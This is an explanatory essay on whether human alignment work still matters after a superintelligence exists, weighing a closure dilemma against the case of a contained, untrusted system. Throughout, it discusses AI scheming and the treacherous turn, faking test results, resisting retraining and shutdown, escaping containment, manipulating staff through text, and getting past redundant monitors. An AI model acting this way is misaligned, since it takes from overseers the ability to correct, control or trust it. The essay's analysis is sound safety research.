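# Does the Window for AI Alignment Work Close When Superintelligence Arrives?

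## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI alignment is research that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and overseers intend. Much of it anticipates superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about how long human safety work can affect the outcome. Some think it can do so only until the first superintelligence exists. Others think it can still matter for a while afterwards, as long as people keep the new system confined and have not yet decided to trust it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers on both sides rely on argument, simplified models and indirect evidence from present systems.

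Suppose a company has just trained a system that outthinks its whole staff. The system runs on an isolated cluster in the company's building, with no internet connection and no customers. A few dozen researchers send it test problems and read the answers. They ask management for another month before anyone decides whether to release it. Could anything they do in that month make a catastrophe less likely?

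According to the closure claim, once a superintelligence exists, only the system itself can strengthen its safeguards, and it will do so only if they are already good enough. The counterpoint is that people can still study the system, change it and decide whether to release it, as long as they keep it within limits and do not yet rely on it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out both halves of the closure claim in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He thought that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be able to thwart any attempt to interfere with its top goal. He also argued that a system with a friendly top goal would not deliberately get rid of it, since doing so would defeat the goal. He concluded that the choice of the initial goal is of the utmost importance. Together, the two points make up most of the case for the closure claim, because a hostile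 system would block the researchers and a friendly one would have little need of them.

The question has recently become practical. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that leading AI companies say they want AI that can do anything a human can. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it already had an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, people decide what needs doing and AI agents do bounded parts of the work.

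### The terms

Bostrom's 2003 paper defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses nearly the same definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He adds that the system must be vastly better than human experts across the board, but need not be as capable as an AI could possibly be. So the company's system is better than the safety team at safety research, and better than the managers at predicting what managers will do. It already counts as a superintelligence, though all it can do so far is print text on a screen. The term refers to a system's ability, and much of the dispute is over how quickly a system could use that ability to gain power.

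A system's alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers or overseers intend, including when nobody can check its work. If researchers ask an aligned system for every flaw in the software that monitors it, the system lists them all, including those no human would have found. People can catch many of a present-day chatbot's mistakes, so a chatbot's good behavior is weaker evidence of alignment in this sense than it looks. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* asks readers to find out whether anyone reporting progress on alignment means product alignment or superintelligence alignment.

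A system is scheming when it hides misaligned aims and behaves well in order to gain trust or power. In the scene, it might report the trivial flaws in the monitoring software and keep quiet about the one it could use. A corrigible system accepts correction and does not undermine it. If the researchers decide to retrain it, it lets them and does not make a hidden copy of itself first. Corrigibility is attractive because people who got the system's aims slightly wrong could still fix them.

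Carlsmith calls the catastrophe in question loss of control. An AI "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its designer nor its user intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its motives or manipulating its own training. If this happens on a large enough scale and nobody corrects it, such AIs gain most of the world's power, and people are either disempowered or killed. Carlsmith does not count power that people hand over voluntarily, though he notes that such transfers make later rogue behavior more effective.

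A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance of such a catastrophe. Examples include a trained reluctance to deceive, a set of tests, a program that cuts the power when the system tries to copy itself, and a rule that two people must approve each experiment. Containment means the safeguards that limit what a system can reach or affect, regardless of its motives. Withholding an internet connection is containment, but a trained reluctance to deceive is not, because it works only through the system's motives. A set of safeguards is minimally adequate when it is just good enough that the system keeps and improves its own safeguards and those of its successors. If asked to design the next model, such a system would include its own honesty training and fix the known flaws in it, whereas a system with inadequate safeguards might leave the training out without telling anyone.

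Outside safety work is safety work done by humans, or by weaker AI systems they trust, rather than by the superintelligence itself. An engineer who writes a new test for deception is doing outside work. If she trusts last year's model to read the new system's transcripts, that is outside work too. The boundary is less clear if she asks the superintelligence to suggest tests, as she probably would in practice.

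Release is when people give a system wide power to act in the world, for example by letting thousands of firms connect it to their bank accounts and servers. After a handoff, which goes further than release, AI systems do nearly all the remaining safety work and make the strategic decisions, such as whether and when to train a successor.

### Four events that "when ASI arrives" runs together

ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. "When ASI arrives" may refer to any of four events, and the closure claim means something different for each.

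| Event | In the scene | The closure claim, dated to this event |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | Training ends and the system sits on the isolated cluster | The extra month is worthless from its first day |
| The company uses it internally | Staff let it write code, run experiments and look after the servers | Work on the idle system can help; work after that cannot |
| The company releases it | Customers connect it to their own systems | Everything done before release can count, including the extra month |
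| Nobody can stop it | It could defeat any attempt to correct it or shut it down | Work counts until that day, whenever it falls |

The claim is close to a truism if "arrives" refers to the point when nobody can correct the system any more, since research into how to correct it would then come too late. If it refers to the point when the system first exists, the claim is bold and needs a further premise. One sufficient premise is that the system becomes unstoppable immediately, or too soon afterwards for anyone to do useful work. Another is that the system would either prevent whatever people could still do or do it better.

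Bostrom has written on both sides of this question. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued, as summarized in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, that people must work out how to control an AI before turning it on, because a running system will resist changes to its final goals. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes the time until a system is technically deployable from any deliberate pause before its rollout at scale. During the pause, he writes, researchers can run the actual system in constrained environments and probe its behavior, and his model assumes that safety progresses fastest in this period. He chooses not to draw a precise line between human-level AI and superintelligence. The two positions differ largely on whether running a system under constraints already counts as turning it on.

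Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, would say that it does. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, holds that humanity gets one real try at superintelligence and that there is no nonlethal way to test a lethal level of it. If he is right, the month on the isolated cluster is already part of the try. But the claim that there is only "one try" is different from the claim that the window closes. Engineers can have plenty to do before the decisive moment even if the project can't be repeated, and how much they can do depends on when that moment comes.

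Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, puts it at the fourth event. He looks for the first point at which AIs would succeed in disempowering humanity if they tried, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. This could take several forms. A single AI could take over alone, or a group could do it by coordinating. Many AIs might also seek power around the same time without a common plan and leave humans with none. Carlsmith distinguishes cases where this happens over a short period from those where it takes longer, because a longer period gives people more time to notice and correct each case. He thinks people can and should try to prevent the single-AI version, and that the others are harder to avoid. He also warns that people may not know when the critical moment is occurring, and that surviving one may only lead to another with a more powerful system.

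The fourth event need not come last. Carlsmith's cases range from an AI that escapes and takes over even though a lab has confined it to a high-security environment and uses it only for safety tests, to AIs that go rogue only after people have voluntarily put them in charge of companies, courts and armies. Internal use lies between the two and is easy to overlook. A company that lets the system run its computer security has released nothing to the public, but it has made it much easier for the system to sabotage that security.

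The events are not always as distinct as the scene makes them. Bostrom uses a single launch date to keep his model simple, but he concedes that there may be no moment of launch, only a gradual series of advances and deployments. Two people can also agree that there is only one critical try but have in mind dates that are years apart. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt lists three things one could call the first critical try: the whole project of handing safety work to AIs, the first time AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build.

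### What it means for the window to be open

The window for outside work is open at a given time if further work from then on would change the probability of catastrophe. In symbols, with $C$ for catastrophe, the quantity that matters is

$$\Delta(t) = P(C \mid \text{outside work stops at } t) - P(C \mid \text{outside work continues after } t).$$

While $\Delta(t)$ is appreciably above zero the window is open. Say that the company's system carries a 20% risk if the researchers stop today and 17% if they use their month. Then the window is open by three percentage points. If the figure is 20% either way, it is closed, however many people are still at their desks. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

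A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay applies the same idea to a whole series of systems. In his view, each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, which depends heavily on what people did beforehand with weaker systems. He accepts that there will be critical tries but disagrees with Yudkowsky about the size of $\Delta$, meaning how much preparation changes the odds.

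Work can continue without changing $\Delta$. In *When do alignment researchers retire?*, Taylor (2024) asked when human involvement in alignment research would stop being useful. Greenblatt replied that people might go on working out what should happen with the future for tens or hundreds of years. That work could be worthwhile without changing the risk of losing control. The window can also close because little risk remains. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, because he expects current strategies to be enough. His reason doesn't depend on a superintelligence arriving, so it doesn't support the closure claim.

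Bostrom's 2026 paper points out that safety work can make a system less dangerous and can also tell people how dangerous it is, and that the second kind has value only if those in charge let the results affect what they do. A month of testing achieves nothing if management will release the system on the first of next month regardless. Delay can also add risk. If a less careful rival would reach the same capability within the month, the delay could add more risk than the research removes. A developer's lead time is how long it can delay before such a rival catches up. The $\Delta$ in the formula has to include the risk added by delay as well as the risk removed by research.

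An example in Yudkowsky's essay shows how a window can outlast the event expected to close it. No repair crew could reach NASA's Viking 1 lander after its launch in 1975, but its engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after six years of operation on Mars, they sent an update meant to protect its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a clever channel for later fixes does not remove the underlying inaccessibility, because an error can break the channel itself. He is right, but the engineers could still do something useful for years after launch, until they lost the channel. For an AI system, the corresponding channel is people's ability to test it, retrain it and switch it off.

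### One aligned system and all the later ones

Carlsmith's definition distinguishes solving the alignment problem from aligning the first superintelligence. He starts from two goals. Safety means avoiding loss of control, and Benefits means having access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. People solve the alignment problem if they achieve both goals while also building superintelligent agents and becoming able to draw safely on those agents' main beneficial abilities. They need only access, so they have still solved the problem if they could have used the system to cure cancer but chose not to.

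Other outcomes fall short of this but are not failures. People have avoided the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and have handled it if they build them and keep control but can use them safely only for a narrow job such as mathematics, or only in very restrictive environments. The company in the scene could handle the problem for some time by using its superintelligence only to prove theorems on an isolated cluster.

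A full solution in Carlsmith's sense provides safe, superintelligent help with the next problem, though Carlsmith allows that the AI might try its hardest and report that it cannot find a safe way to go further. A full solution does not require the AI to share human values perfectly. It also does not mean that anyone can safely build still more capable systems, match the pace of reckless competitors, or rule out loss of control for good. Disaster could even follow soon afterwards, for example because another developer's rogue AI is already loose.

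He does set one condition about successors. At least some of the superintelligent systems, given the options they actually have, must choose to help make the next generation safe, so their motives have to favor keeping later systems safe and useful. Minimally adequate safeguards would have to secure something close to this, and the closure claim depends heavily on it. A system might do every task its developers set it honestly and well, yet pay no particular attention to whether its successor will do the same. Its developers would then still have to do safety work themselves on the next superintelligence, even though they had aligned this one.

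## The argument that outside work stops mattering

To defend the closure claim, someone has to show that outside work would make no difference whatever kind of superintelligence people had built. The argument is a dilemma with four premises:

1. A superintelligence is either adequately aligned or it is not.
2. If it is, it does safety work better than people do, so their work is redundant.
3. If it is not, it resists correction and people cannot overpower it, so their work is futile.
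4. There is no third case.

If all four claims are true, outside safety work stops mattering on the day a superintelligence exists. The researchers with the isolated cluster waste their extra month, and they can know this without finding out which kind of system they have.

The argument doesn't depend on alignment being hard. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to be aligned can accept the argument as easily as someone who expects it to kill everyone. Both would agree that nobody can change the outcome once it arrives.

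### What follows from definitions and what needs evidence

Premise 1 is true by logic once someone has decided how much alignment is adequate, which is itself a hard question. The premise is about the system itself, not what anyone knows about it.

Premise 2 is partly true by definition, since a superintelligence is better than the best humans at safety research. But whether people's work becomes redundant also depends on two empirical questions: whether the system actually does the safety work, and whether any part of that work needs people.

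Premise 3 contains two empirical claims, that a misaligned superintelligence would want to resist correction and that it would succeed. A superintelligence is by definition a better strategist than any human, but it could still lose from a weak enough position, just as a chess grandmaster with only a king loses to any club player who still has a queen.

Premise 4 is a much stronger claim than the similar-sounding premise 1, because it covers the system's situation as well as the kind of system it is.

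Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the best-known case for premise 3 in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A Lawfare reviewer found that their thesis depends on three questions they don't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The difficulty of alignment affects only the odds of each half of the dilemma, but the other two questions affect whether the dilemma is sound.

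### Why a misaligned system would protect its aims

Suppose the company's system aims to prove as many theorems as possible, and the researchers want to retrain it to prove only theorems that mathematicians find useful. The system can predict that it would prove fewer theorems after the retraining, so its current aim gives it a reason to prevent the change. MIRI argues more generally that a system will try to avoid having its goal changed unless the new goal would serve the old one equally well. This reasoning doesn't assume a survival instinct or a dislike of people, and it also applies to shutdown, because a system that is switched off proves no theorems.

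Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a more cautious version of the claim. He writes that agents much more intelligent than people would "plausibly" have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives are problematic. These incentives are instrumental because power is a means to many other ends.

MIRI illustrates the idea with the chess program Stockfish, which keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does and finds another plan if one is blocked. But Stockfish does nothing to stop its user from closing the program mid-game, because its calculations cover only the board. A persistent system will resist its operators when it also takes them and its own off switch into account, and when its aims extend beyond the current task. A superintelligence would certainly understand its operators, but it is less certain that its aims would extend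 that far. MIRI thinks they very likely would, because long projects in an unpredictable world require a disposition to keep returning to the target despite obstacles. That is a reason to expect such aims in most very capable systems, but it doesn't prove that all of them would have such aims.

A commenter under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* thinks the whole dispute may depend on what kind of system failed alignment produces. If it produces a schemer that wants to seize power, he argues, people get only one try. But it might instead produce a system that exploits flaws in how its trainers score it (reward hacking), or one that just behaves erratically in unfamiliar situations. Those failures need not be fatal. Suppose the company's system fakes test results because its training rewarded that, but has no plans beyond its current task. The researchers could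 catch it and retrain it, so premise 3 would be false of that system even though it is misaligned.

Premise 3 also concerns who would win. As a lower bound, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that physical experiments would not speed up as much, but it expects fast thinkers to find ways to need fewer of them.

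MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky first published in 2022, lists several abilities that would make a system dangerous. One is breaking onto the internet and building something smarter than itself on hacked machines. Another is manipulating people as if they were machinery, given any two-way channel to them. By that second standard, the company's system is dangerous as soon as the staff type in a question and read the answer. Yudkowsky accepts this, and he thinks that producing text for humans to read would probably be enough for a much smarter system to get out. If he is right, isolation achieves little, and the dilemma becomes much stronger. Whether the system would want to escape is a separate question.

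### The treacherous turn

The researchers might not be able to find out what the system wants by testing it. Bostrom described this problem in his 2014 book and called it the treacherous turn. An unfriendly AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would retrain or switch off one that didn't. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating without warning. Until then, a friendly system and an unfriendly one do the same things, so people can't tell which one they have from its good behavior in a test environment.

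A little probability shows how much this argument assumes. After a system passes a test, the odds that it is aligned are

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}.$$

If both kinds of system always pass, the last fraction is 1 and the test provides no evidence. But if a misaligned system fails one test in ten and an aligned one always passes, thirty passes in a row would multiply the odds of alignment by about 24, as long as the tests are independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a system that has worked out how to pass one test has probably worked out how to pass most of the others. Still, the treacherous turn makes testing useless only if the concealment is close to perfect.

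Bostrom also described a version that involves no deception, in which an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, the only way to do this is to be pleasant and useful. When it becomes more capable, it discovers that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. The early good behavior was sincere, and researchers who could read the AI's thoughts at that stage would have found no hidden plan, so better lie detection would not help here as it would with the deceptive version.

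### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares build on this by arguing that, at some level of ability, a misaligned system could defeat humanity if it tried. People have to develop their alignment methods below that level, where they can survive a failure. Above it, a bad enough failure would leave no chance to try again. So the methods must work the first time a system could win, which Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", even though nobody has been able to test them under that condition.

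Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems. In *AGI Ruin* he guesses that with unlimited retries humanity would work out within a hundred years which ideas worked. But he worries that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over well to more intelligent ones. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so problems can appear for the first time at the higher level, or come back after an earlier fix.

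One of those problems is that a system may behave well to fool its programmers. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky supposes that this problem falls about in the middle of the order in which alignment problems naturally appear. If so, about half of them would first appear after systems had begun to deceive their programmers. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in the laboratory. That would be enough only if they predicted all the dangerous ones, reproduced them in the right form, and found solutions that still worked on the real system. Some problems might be impossible to reproduce this way, such as how a system behaves when it really can kill and replace its programmers.

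*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives NASA's Mars Observer probe as an example of a failure to carry over. The engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test on the ground. They lost contact with the probe in 1993, after eleven months in space and three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that a valve had leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidizer vapor throughout the journey, and that these exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

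*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that people must solve alignment before anyone creates a superintelligence, because there will be no trial and error afterwards, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. This is the bold form of the closure claim. But the argument about first critical tries shows only that the window closes when a system could win. It needs premise 3, or something like it, to show that a superintelligence could win from its first day. The book's conclusion is also conditional. The reviewer in *Book Review* takes the title to mean that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions with anything close to current techniques, and would add "probably."

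In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith says the phrase "first critical try" can make a situation sound worse than it is. Drinking from a bottle of water is also a critical try, since a drinker killed by poison can't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, after enough practice in similar but less dangerous conditions. He thinks the central worry is a separate one, that people can't learn enough about AI from safer cases. An AI that actively hides its aims would be one reason to believe this.

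### Whether near-misses would teach enough

If AI improves gradually, people may see many failures before one is fatal. An early system might get caught trying to copy itself to another server, or lie clumsily about what it had done. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get the first critical try right but expects them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. Another researcher, Sam Marks, adds that AIs may begin to deceive before they are good at it.

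In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, his defenders answer that he never denied any of this, and that the question is whether people will learn *enough*. One of them compares it to asking whether an artist will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, which can't be answered by explaining that selling paintings brings in money. This is a fair reply, but it turns the argument into a disagreement about amounts that neither side has measured. Another commenter suggests treating it as a problem of control that depends on how fast a system goes off course compared with how fast people can notice and correct it.

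Yudkowsky compares this to the German invasion of France in 1940. The Germans crossed the border one battalion after another, but the French still had no time to rebuild the Maginot Line, their chain of border forts, before they lost the war. Near-misses with AI likewise help only if people can learn from them before the next system arrives.

A long exchange under *The Problem* in August 2025 was about how much time there will be. A critic argued that the essay's account of the danger leaves out an important possibility, that AIs about as good as people at software engineering, machine learning research and computer security could exist for several years before wildly better ones. Everyone would then see how important AI was, and researchers could observe when these systems turned out misaligned and try out remedies. They could also have the systems do safety research, guard a later superintelligence,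 or take on jobs that nobody would trust a superintelligence to do.

A commenter defending the essay asked whether a three-year window with near-human systems would change the conclusion. Someone answered that it would make an AI takeover about three times less likely, and much harder to analyze. Another defender was unmoved because the various hopeful stories seemed likely to fail for the same reasons, so having many of them added little. These are personal judgments that nobody in the exchange derived from data.

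Another commenter there gave more detailed numbers, putting about 60% on AIs not scheming until somewhat after they outperform the top human experts at nearly everything. He put about 35% on this happening and people also having a fair amount of time with such systems and successfully handing the alignment work over to them. His estimate bears directly on premise 3, because a system that outperforms the top experts at nearly everything meets or comes close to the definition of a superintelligence. If he is right, people could work with such a system for a while without it scheming against them.

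Yudkowsky joined the exchange to say that slow progress doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a city is raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Experience with the baby dragon has to carry over to the adult, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners. At some point the city depends on a method it has tried only on dragons too weak to destroy it.

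Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that this doesn't show the method will fail. People often test a machine in one place and use it in another, and a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that the step is dangerous, one has to say which differences matter. He thinks the most important one is whether the AIs are working against people, because they would then hide the problems people need to see. So he wants to make sure they aren't working against people by the time they could win.

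Shlegeris also distinguishes the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which their plots would succeed. If plotting starts much earlier, researchers can study it in systems that are too weak to win. If it starts much later, they will have very capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help with alignment. The situation is worst when the two levels are close together, and he sees no strong argument that they must be. He claims only that the dragon analogy doesn't address his arguments, not that they are very robust.

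Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical case in which two dozen things change between the systems people can safely test and the systems that could kill them. People notice twelve of the changes in advance because milder forms have already appeared. They think of six more and test for them, and the remaining six surprise them. If the surprises cause one-third of their solutions to fail, everyone dies. When others later asked for examples of such changes, his list included AIs becoming smarter than any individual, then smarter than humanity, and earlier AIs writing the later ones.

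Another commenter objected that this assumes people need every solution to work. Suppose there are six solutions, each with an independent two-thirds chance of holding. If people need all six, the chance of survival is $(2/3)^6$, or about 9%. If any one is enough, as when any of six monitors can trigger a shutdown, it is $1-(1/3)^6$, or about 99.9%. This calculation is only an illustration, and real safeguards would fall somewhere between the two cases. A superintelligence that has found a way past one monitor may be able to use the same trick on the rest, and a monitor's warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it. But Yudkowsky's conclusion follows from his numbers only if every safeguard has to work, and some safeguards are backups for others.

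Another objection is that if the AI also has to get a takeover right the first time, its first attempt is likely to fail. A commenter answered that both sides in a war get one try and one of them still wins. He also doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent later ones for good. That seems right about the world as a whole, but for a company with a single system on an isolated cluster, one failed escape attempt could be enough to stop a release.

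### The case the dilemma leaves out

All of this tests premise 3, but the conclusion can fail even if premises 1, 2 and 3 are true of systems at large. Premises 2 and 3 each assume something about the system's situation that premise 1 doesn't mention. The aligned system makes people's work redundant only if people rely on its work, and the misaligned system makes their work futile only if it has the means to stop them. Neither condition holds during the company's month on the isolated cluster.

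| | Relied on, or free to act | Contained and not yet trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Adequately aligned | It takes over the safety work | It could do the work, but people can't yet tell whether to rely on it |
| Not adequately aligned | It resists and wins | It may want to resist but lacks the means |

The dilemma covers the left-hand column, but the researchers are in the right-hand column and don't know which row they are in. Suppose their system writes a new test for deception and recommends using it on the next model. The test might be excellent if the system is aligned, or have a gap that only the system could find if it is misaligned. Until the researchers have some reason to trust the system, they have to check the test themselves or have a weaker AI they trust do it. This checking isn't redundant, and it isn't futile as long as the containment holds. Premise 4 rules out this situation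 without an argument, so the case for closure depends mostly on that premise.

MIRI addresses the contained case in *The Problem*. It grants that people could keep a superintelligence from doing harm by burying it deep underground without network connections or human contact, but says that it would then be useless. It argues that companies build AI to affect the world, so they give it the access it needs. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes the related point that a sponge is safe too, but building one doesn't stop a careless rival from destroying the world six months later.

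Both replies are about how long people would keep a system contained, and why. They give good reasons to expect the period to be short, since the company loses money every week it waits and its rivals keep working. But even while customers can't use the system, the people deciding whether to release it can study it. They might find a flaw that leads them to delay, or to retrain the system first. The buried system is an extreme case. The company's researchers talk to theirs, which lets them learn from it but also gives it the channel that Yudkowsky worries about.

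Yudkowsky also objects more directly in a parenthetical remark in *AGI Ruin*, where he says that people wouldn't be working on a live unaligned superintelligence in order to align it. On his view, anyone who can study such a system is already within its reach, so the right-hand column is empty or nearly empty. Premise 4 needs this reply, which is an empirical claim about what a superintelligence could do through a narrow channel and doesn't follow from the meaning of "superintelligence".

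Some developers are planning for something like the contained case. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends making it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let people change course after they have built or deployed a misaligned model. The plan is for early AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, so it doesn't show that the same safeguards would work on a superintelligence. But it assumes that people can discover a system is misaligned after they have built it and still do something about it.

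### Adding up the three cases

The value of outside work at a given time is $\Delta(t)$, the risk it would remove from then on. Since nobody knows which case will apply, each case counts in proportion to its probability:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{value of outside work} ={}& P(\text{adequate}) \times \text{gain there} \\
&+ P(\text{inadequate and free}) \times \text{gain there} \\
&+ P(\text{contained, not trusted}) \times \text{gain there}.
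\end{aligned}
$$

Here "adequate" means the system is adequately aligned and people no longer keep it contained. "Inadequate and free" covers a system that escaped or that people released by mistake. A contained system that people don't yet trust belongs in the last case, whatever its aims, so no system is counted twice. Each gain is the number of percentage points by which further outside work would lower the chance of catastrophe in that case. A gain is negative if delay adds more risk than the work removes.

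According to the closure claim, three of these six quantities are zero. Under premise 2, the gain is zero when the system is adequate, and under premise 3, it is zero when the system is inadequate and free. Under premise 4, the probability of the contained case is zero, so it doesn't matter how much people could achieve in that case.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose also that the aligned system never causes a catastrophe, that the free, misaligned one always does, and that outside work lowers the risk in the contained case from 50% to 40%.

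| Case | Probability | Risk if outside work stops | Risk if it continues | Contribution to the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Inadequate and free | 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Contained, not trusted | 0.2 | 50% | 40% | 2 points |
| All cases together | 1.0 | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

The work lowers the total risk by two percentage points, even though premises 2 and 3 hold exactly in this example. If the contained case had a probability of only 0.02, the same work would lower it by 0.2 points. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would escape within hours can therefore put the work's value close to zero without claiming it is exactly zero.

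The first two gains may also be above zero. If the aligned system still left a 5% risk that only people's work could remove, that work would add another two points (0.4 × 5). Work done before a superintelligence exists can also change the probabilities. With the numbers in the table, moving five points of probability from "inadequate and free" to "adequate" lowers the total risk by five points, more than all the work on the contained system does. So a person can reasonably prefer to spend money on safety work now and still reject the closure claim.

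## How well aligned is well enough

Alignment comes in degrees, although the dilemma sorts systems into adequately and inadequately aligned. No developer expects to get a system's aims exactly right, so any real system will have some faults, and the closure claim depends on what the system does about them. Minimally adequate safeguards are therefore those just good enough that the system repairs its remaining faults rather than keeping them or making them worse.

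Suppose the company's system slightly overstates its confidence in its results. When the researchers ask it to help design the next model, it might point out this fault and propose training to remove it, and after a few generations its successors would be reliable. Or it might propose training that rewards confident answers, because those have always earned it high scores. The same fault would then make its successors dangerous after a few generations.

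Researchers call the region above such a threshold a basin of attraction. A marble that starts anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, while one that starts just outside the rim rolls away. If alignment works like this, people only need to get one system above the threshold. Otherwise, they have to keep doing safety work on every generation of systems.

### A basin of corrigibility

The idea goes back to Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). In his view, a corrigible AI accepts correction and also helps people find their mistakes, keeps them informed and in control, and makes sure later AI systems do the same.

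Agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences. So if a system has a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, it will pass the distortion on, and its successors may add more. But a corrigible system wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. It may have only a rough idea of them, but it knows the overseer would want that idea to improve. Many imperfect starting points therefore lead to the same place. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than crossing a balance beam, where a walker could fall at any moment.

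He thinks a system could get into this basin without understanding human values deeply. It would have to predict, for example, that people want it to turn off when they press the off button and that they don't want it to lie to them. More intelligent systems should be better at such predictions.

The system's reason for accepting correction also matters. If it accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and expects correction to serve them, a slight difference in values would give it a reason to resist. In Christiano's version, the system accepts correction because the overseer wants it to right now, and a small error about something else doesn't remove that reason.

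Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme and unforeseen ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it examines and might reject. He calls this argument "not at all formal" and grants that some small changes to a mind would put it outside the basin, and that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against the ordinary unreliability of machine learning.

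### A basin for systems that learn values

Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024) relies more on the system to align itself. The paper starts from value learning, in which an AI investigates what people want, beginning with a best guess and revising it as evidence comes in. The AI should end up with the right answer unless its first guess is very bad. Dearnaley argues that any sufficiently capable system that is close enough to alignment would see the need for value learning and adopt it, even if nobody had designed it to.

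A system has a problem deciding whether to replace its current way of choosing between outcomes, $U$, with a proposed alternative, $U'$. It will always refuse if it decides using $U$, because $U'$ would sometimes lead to different choices, and always switch if it decides using $U'$, so it can't learn which is better either way. Dearnaley's solution is for the system to treat this as a scientific question and gather evidence about which of the two is closer to what its creators would want if they knew more and could think better.

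He lists three requirements. First, the system must be willing to change how it chooses, and must stay willing after each change. Second, it must understand that people want it to be aligned, and care about that. Third, the system and the people helping it must make net progress on a large research project without leaving the basin. A well-meaning system could fail the third requirement just by being bad at research.

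Dearnaley also sets out a 23-step argument that he thinks would persuade such a system. The most important step is that a manufactured object gets its purpose from its maker, so an AI that finds it cares about itself for its own sake should regard this as a construction flaw. A system with only a little self-interest would accept the argument and let people remove the flaw, while a very selfish one might agree that its self-interest was a mistake and carry on anyway. The border of the basin lies somewhere in between, where the two motives balance. He thinks a language model trained only on human writing would very likely pick up enough self-interest to start outside the basin.

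A commenter objects that "purpose" can mean either the reason people made something or the thing's own aim. A system could understand that its makers had wanted something else and not care. Dearnaley agrees that the hard part is reliably getting a system to act as if its purpose is to do what people want, and he suggests detailed prompts and better training examples. This is a big concession, because it means his argument explains only why a system that already cares what people want would get better at providing it, and training still has to make the system care.

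### A basin of good deference

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) asks how good AIs must be before people can safely hand the work over to them. It describes AIs as being in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without they or their successors causing a catastrophe. After the handoff, the AIs would also have to deal with outside dangers such as rival projects.

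A corrigible AI could build a disastrous successor without scheming. It might sincerely want to help and hide nothing, but wrongly believe that its new training method is safe. Redwood Research thinks that, on the path AI developers are likely to follow by default, somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that aren't good enough for the job than from AIs that scheme. For a careful developer with months of lead time, most of the remaining risk probably comes from scheming. The essay mostly assumes that the developer has dealt with scheming separately, and discusses what else the AIs need.

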